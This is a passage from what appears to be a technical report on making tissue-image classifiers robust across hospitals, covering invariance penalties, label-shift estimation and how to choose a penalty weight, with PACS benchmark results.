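For example, suppose that among patches with a given cell shape, some protein measurement averages 10 in tumours and 2 in normal tissue at every hospital. At a new hospital, patches with that shape average 4. If a share $t$ of them are tumours, then $10t+2(1-t)=4$, so $t$ is 25%, whatever the share was in training. The method needs a measurement whose average for each label and shape is the same at every hospital, and the tumour and normal averages must differ. If they were 3 and 2 instead of 10 and 2, an error of 0.1 in the new hospital's average would change the estimate of $t$ by 10 percentage points.

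Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently outperformed standard and invariance-based methods on simulations and on data from a light tunnel, an optical device in which researchers can change one variable at a time. A developer who must finalize the model before seeing any patches from the new hospital can't use this method.

### Where invariance methods win

Supporters of invariance can answer that benchmarks such as PACS are a poor test, because a penalty can help little unless the relation between some strong feature and the label changes. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear causal models, large shifts create large differences in risk between candidate predictors, which makes causal knowledge more valuable.

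Strong enforcement is best justified where the premises hold by construction. In the coloured-digit experiment of Galstyan and colleagues, colour's relationship to the label varied between domains but shape's did not, and the method that achieved invariance across all domains brought the test error down to the training error. Wu and colleagues point to *anticausal* problems, in which the label causes the features. Any feature that the label affects in the same way in every domain is then conditionally invariant. Tissue images fit this description if disease changes the cells in the same way at every hospital and the encoder removes the effects of the stain.

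Results on natural images also offer some support, though for selective matching. On four DomainBed datasets, MESSI averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for ERM on the same network and 64.2% for the best of the other mixture-of-experts methods. After training on wildlife photographs from 243 camera locations, MESSI had a macro F1 score of 33.2 at new locations, compared with 26.7 and 28.0 for two mixtures of experts without an invariance penalty. (Macro F1 gives every species equal weight and has a maximum of 100.) The wildlife experiment had no ERM baseline without experts.

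### Choosing the weight before deployment

As $\lambda$ increases, the error on held-out patches from the training hospitals can rise for two reasons. In the table of shape and stain, moving from $w=1$ to $w=0$ doubles the training error because the model gives up a feature that works in training, but giving it up protects the model when the feature reverses. In the collapse on PACS, the encoder apparently lost information that it needed in every domain. Accuracy in the training domains can't distinguish these cases, so the developer can't rely on it alone to decide when to stop raising $\lambda$, and also has to test each weight on hospitals left out of training.

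One such hospital is not enough. Vuong and colleagues varied the weight of an information bottleneck on PACS, leaving out each image style in turn.

| Style left out | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 89.8% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Cartoon | 82.4% | 82.2% | 75.9% |
| Photo | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Sketch | 82.6% | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Average | 88.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 100 cuts accuracy on sketches by nearly half, but a developer who tested only on photographs would see almost no difference. The original method used 100 as its default, so developers can't rely on a default setting to avoid this loss.

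A few labelled examples from the new hospital make the choice easier. Kostin and colleagues study this for linear regression. They use causal knowledge to choose $k$ candidate sets of features and train a predictor on source data for each set. For predicting skin cancer, one set might contain only causes of the disease, while another adds a symptom that may have shifted in the new population.

Suppose one of $k$ candidates is the best possible predictor for the new domain, and every other candidate's risk is higher by at least $\Delta$. Given enough source data and a limited shift in the inputs, a suitable procedure can match the best candidate using $n$ labelled examples from the new domain if $\Delta$ is at least of order $(\log k)/n$. Below that order, no procedure can reliably do so. Ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of order $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, with 100 labelled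 examples the better procedure can detect a risk difference of about 0.01 between two candidates, while cross-validation may need a difference of about 0.1.

The six models in the PACS sweep can serve as candidates in the same way. Ten labelled images would almost certainly be enough to detect the collapse at a weight of 10. Detecting the gain from 89.2% to 91.7% is much harder. If the two models disagree on 8% of images, it takes about 530 independent labelled images for the difference to reach two standard errors (this report's calculation). With fewer labels, a buyer can rule out a very bad weight but can't identify the best one.
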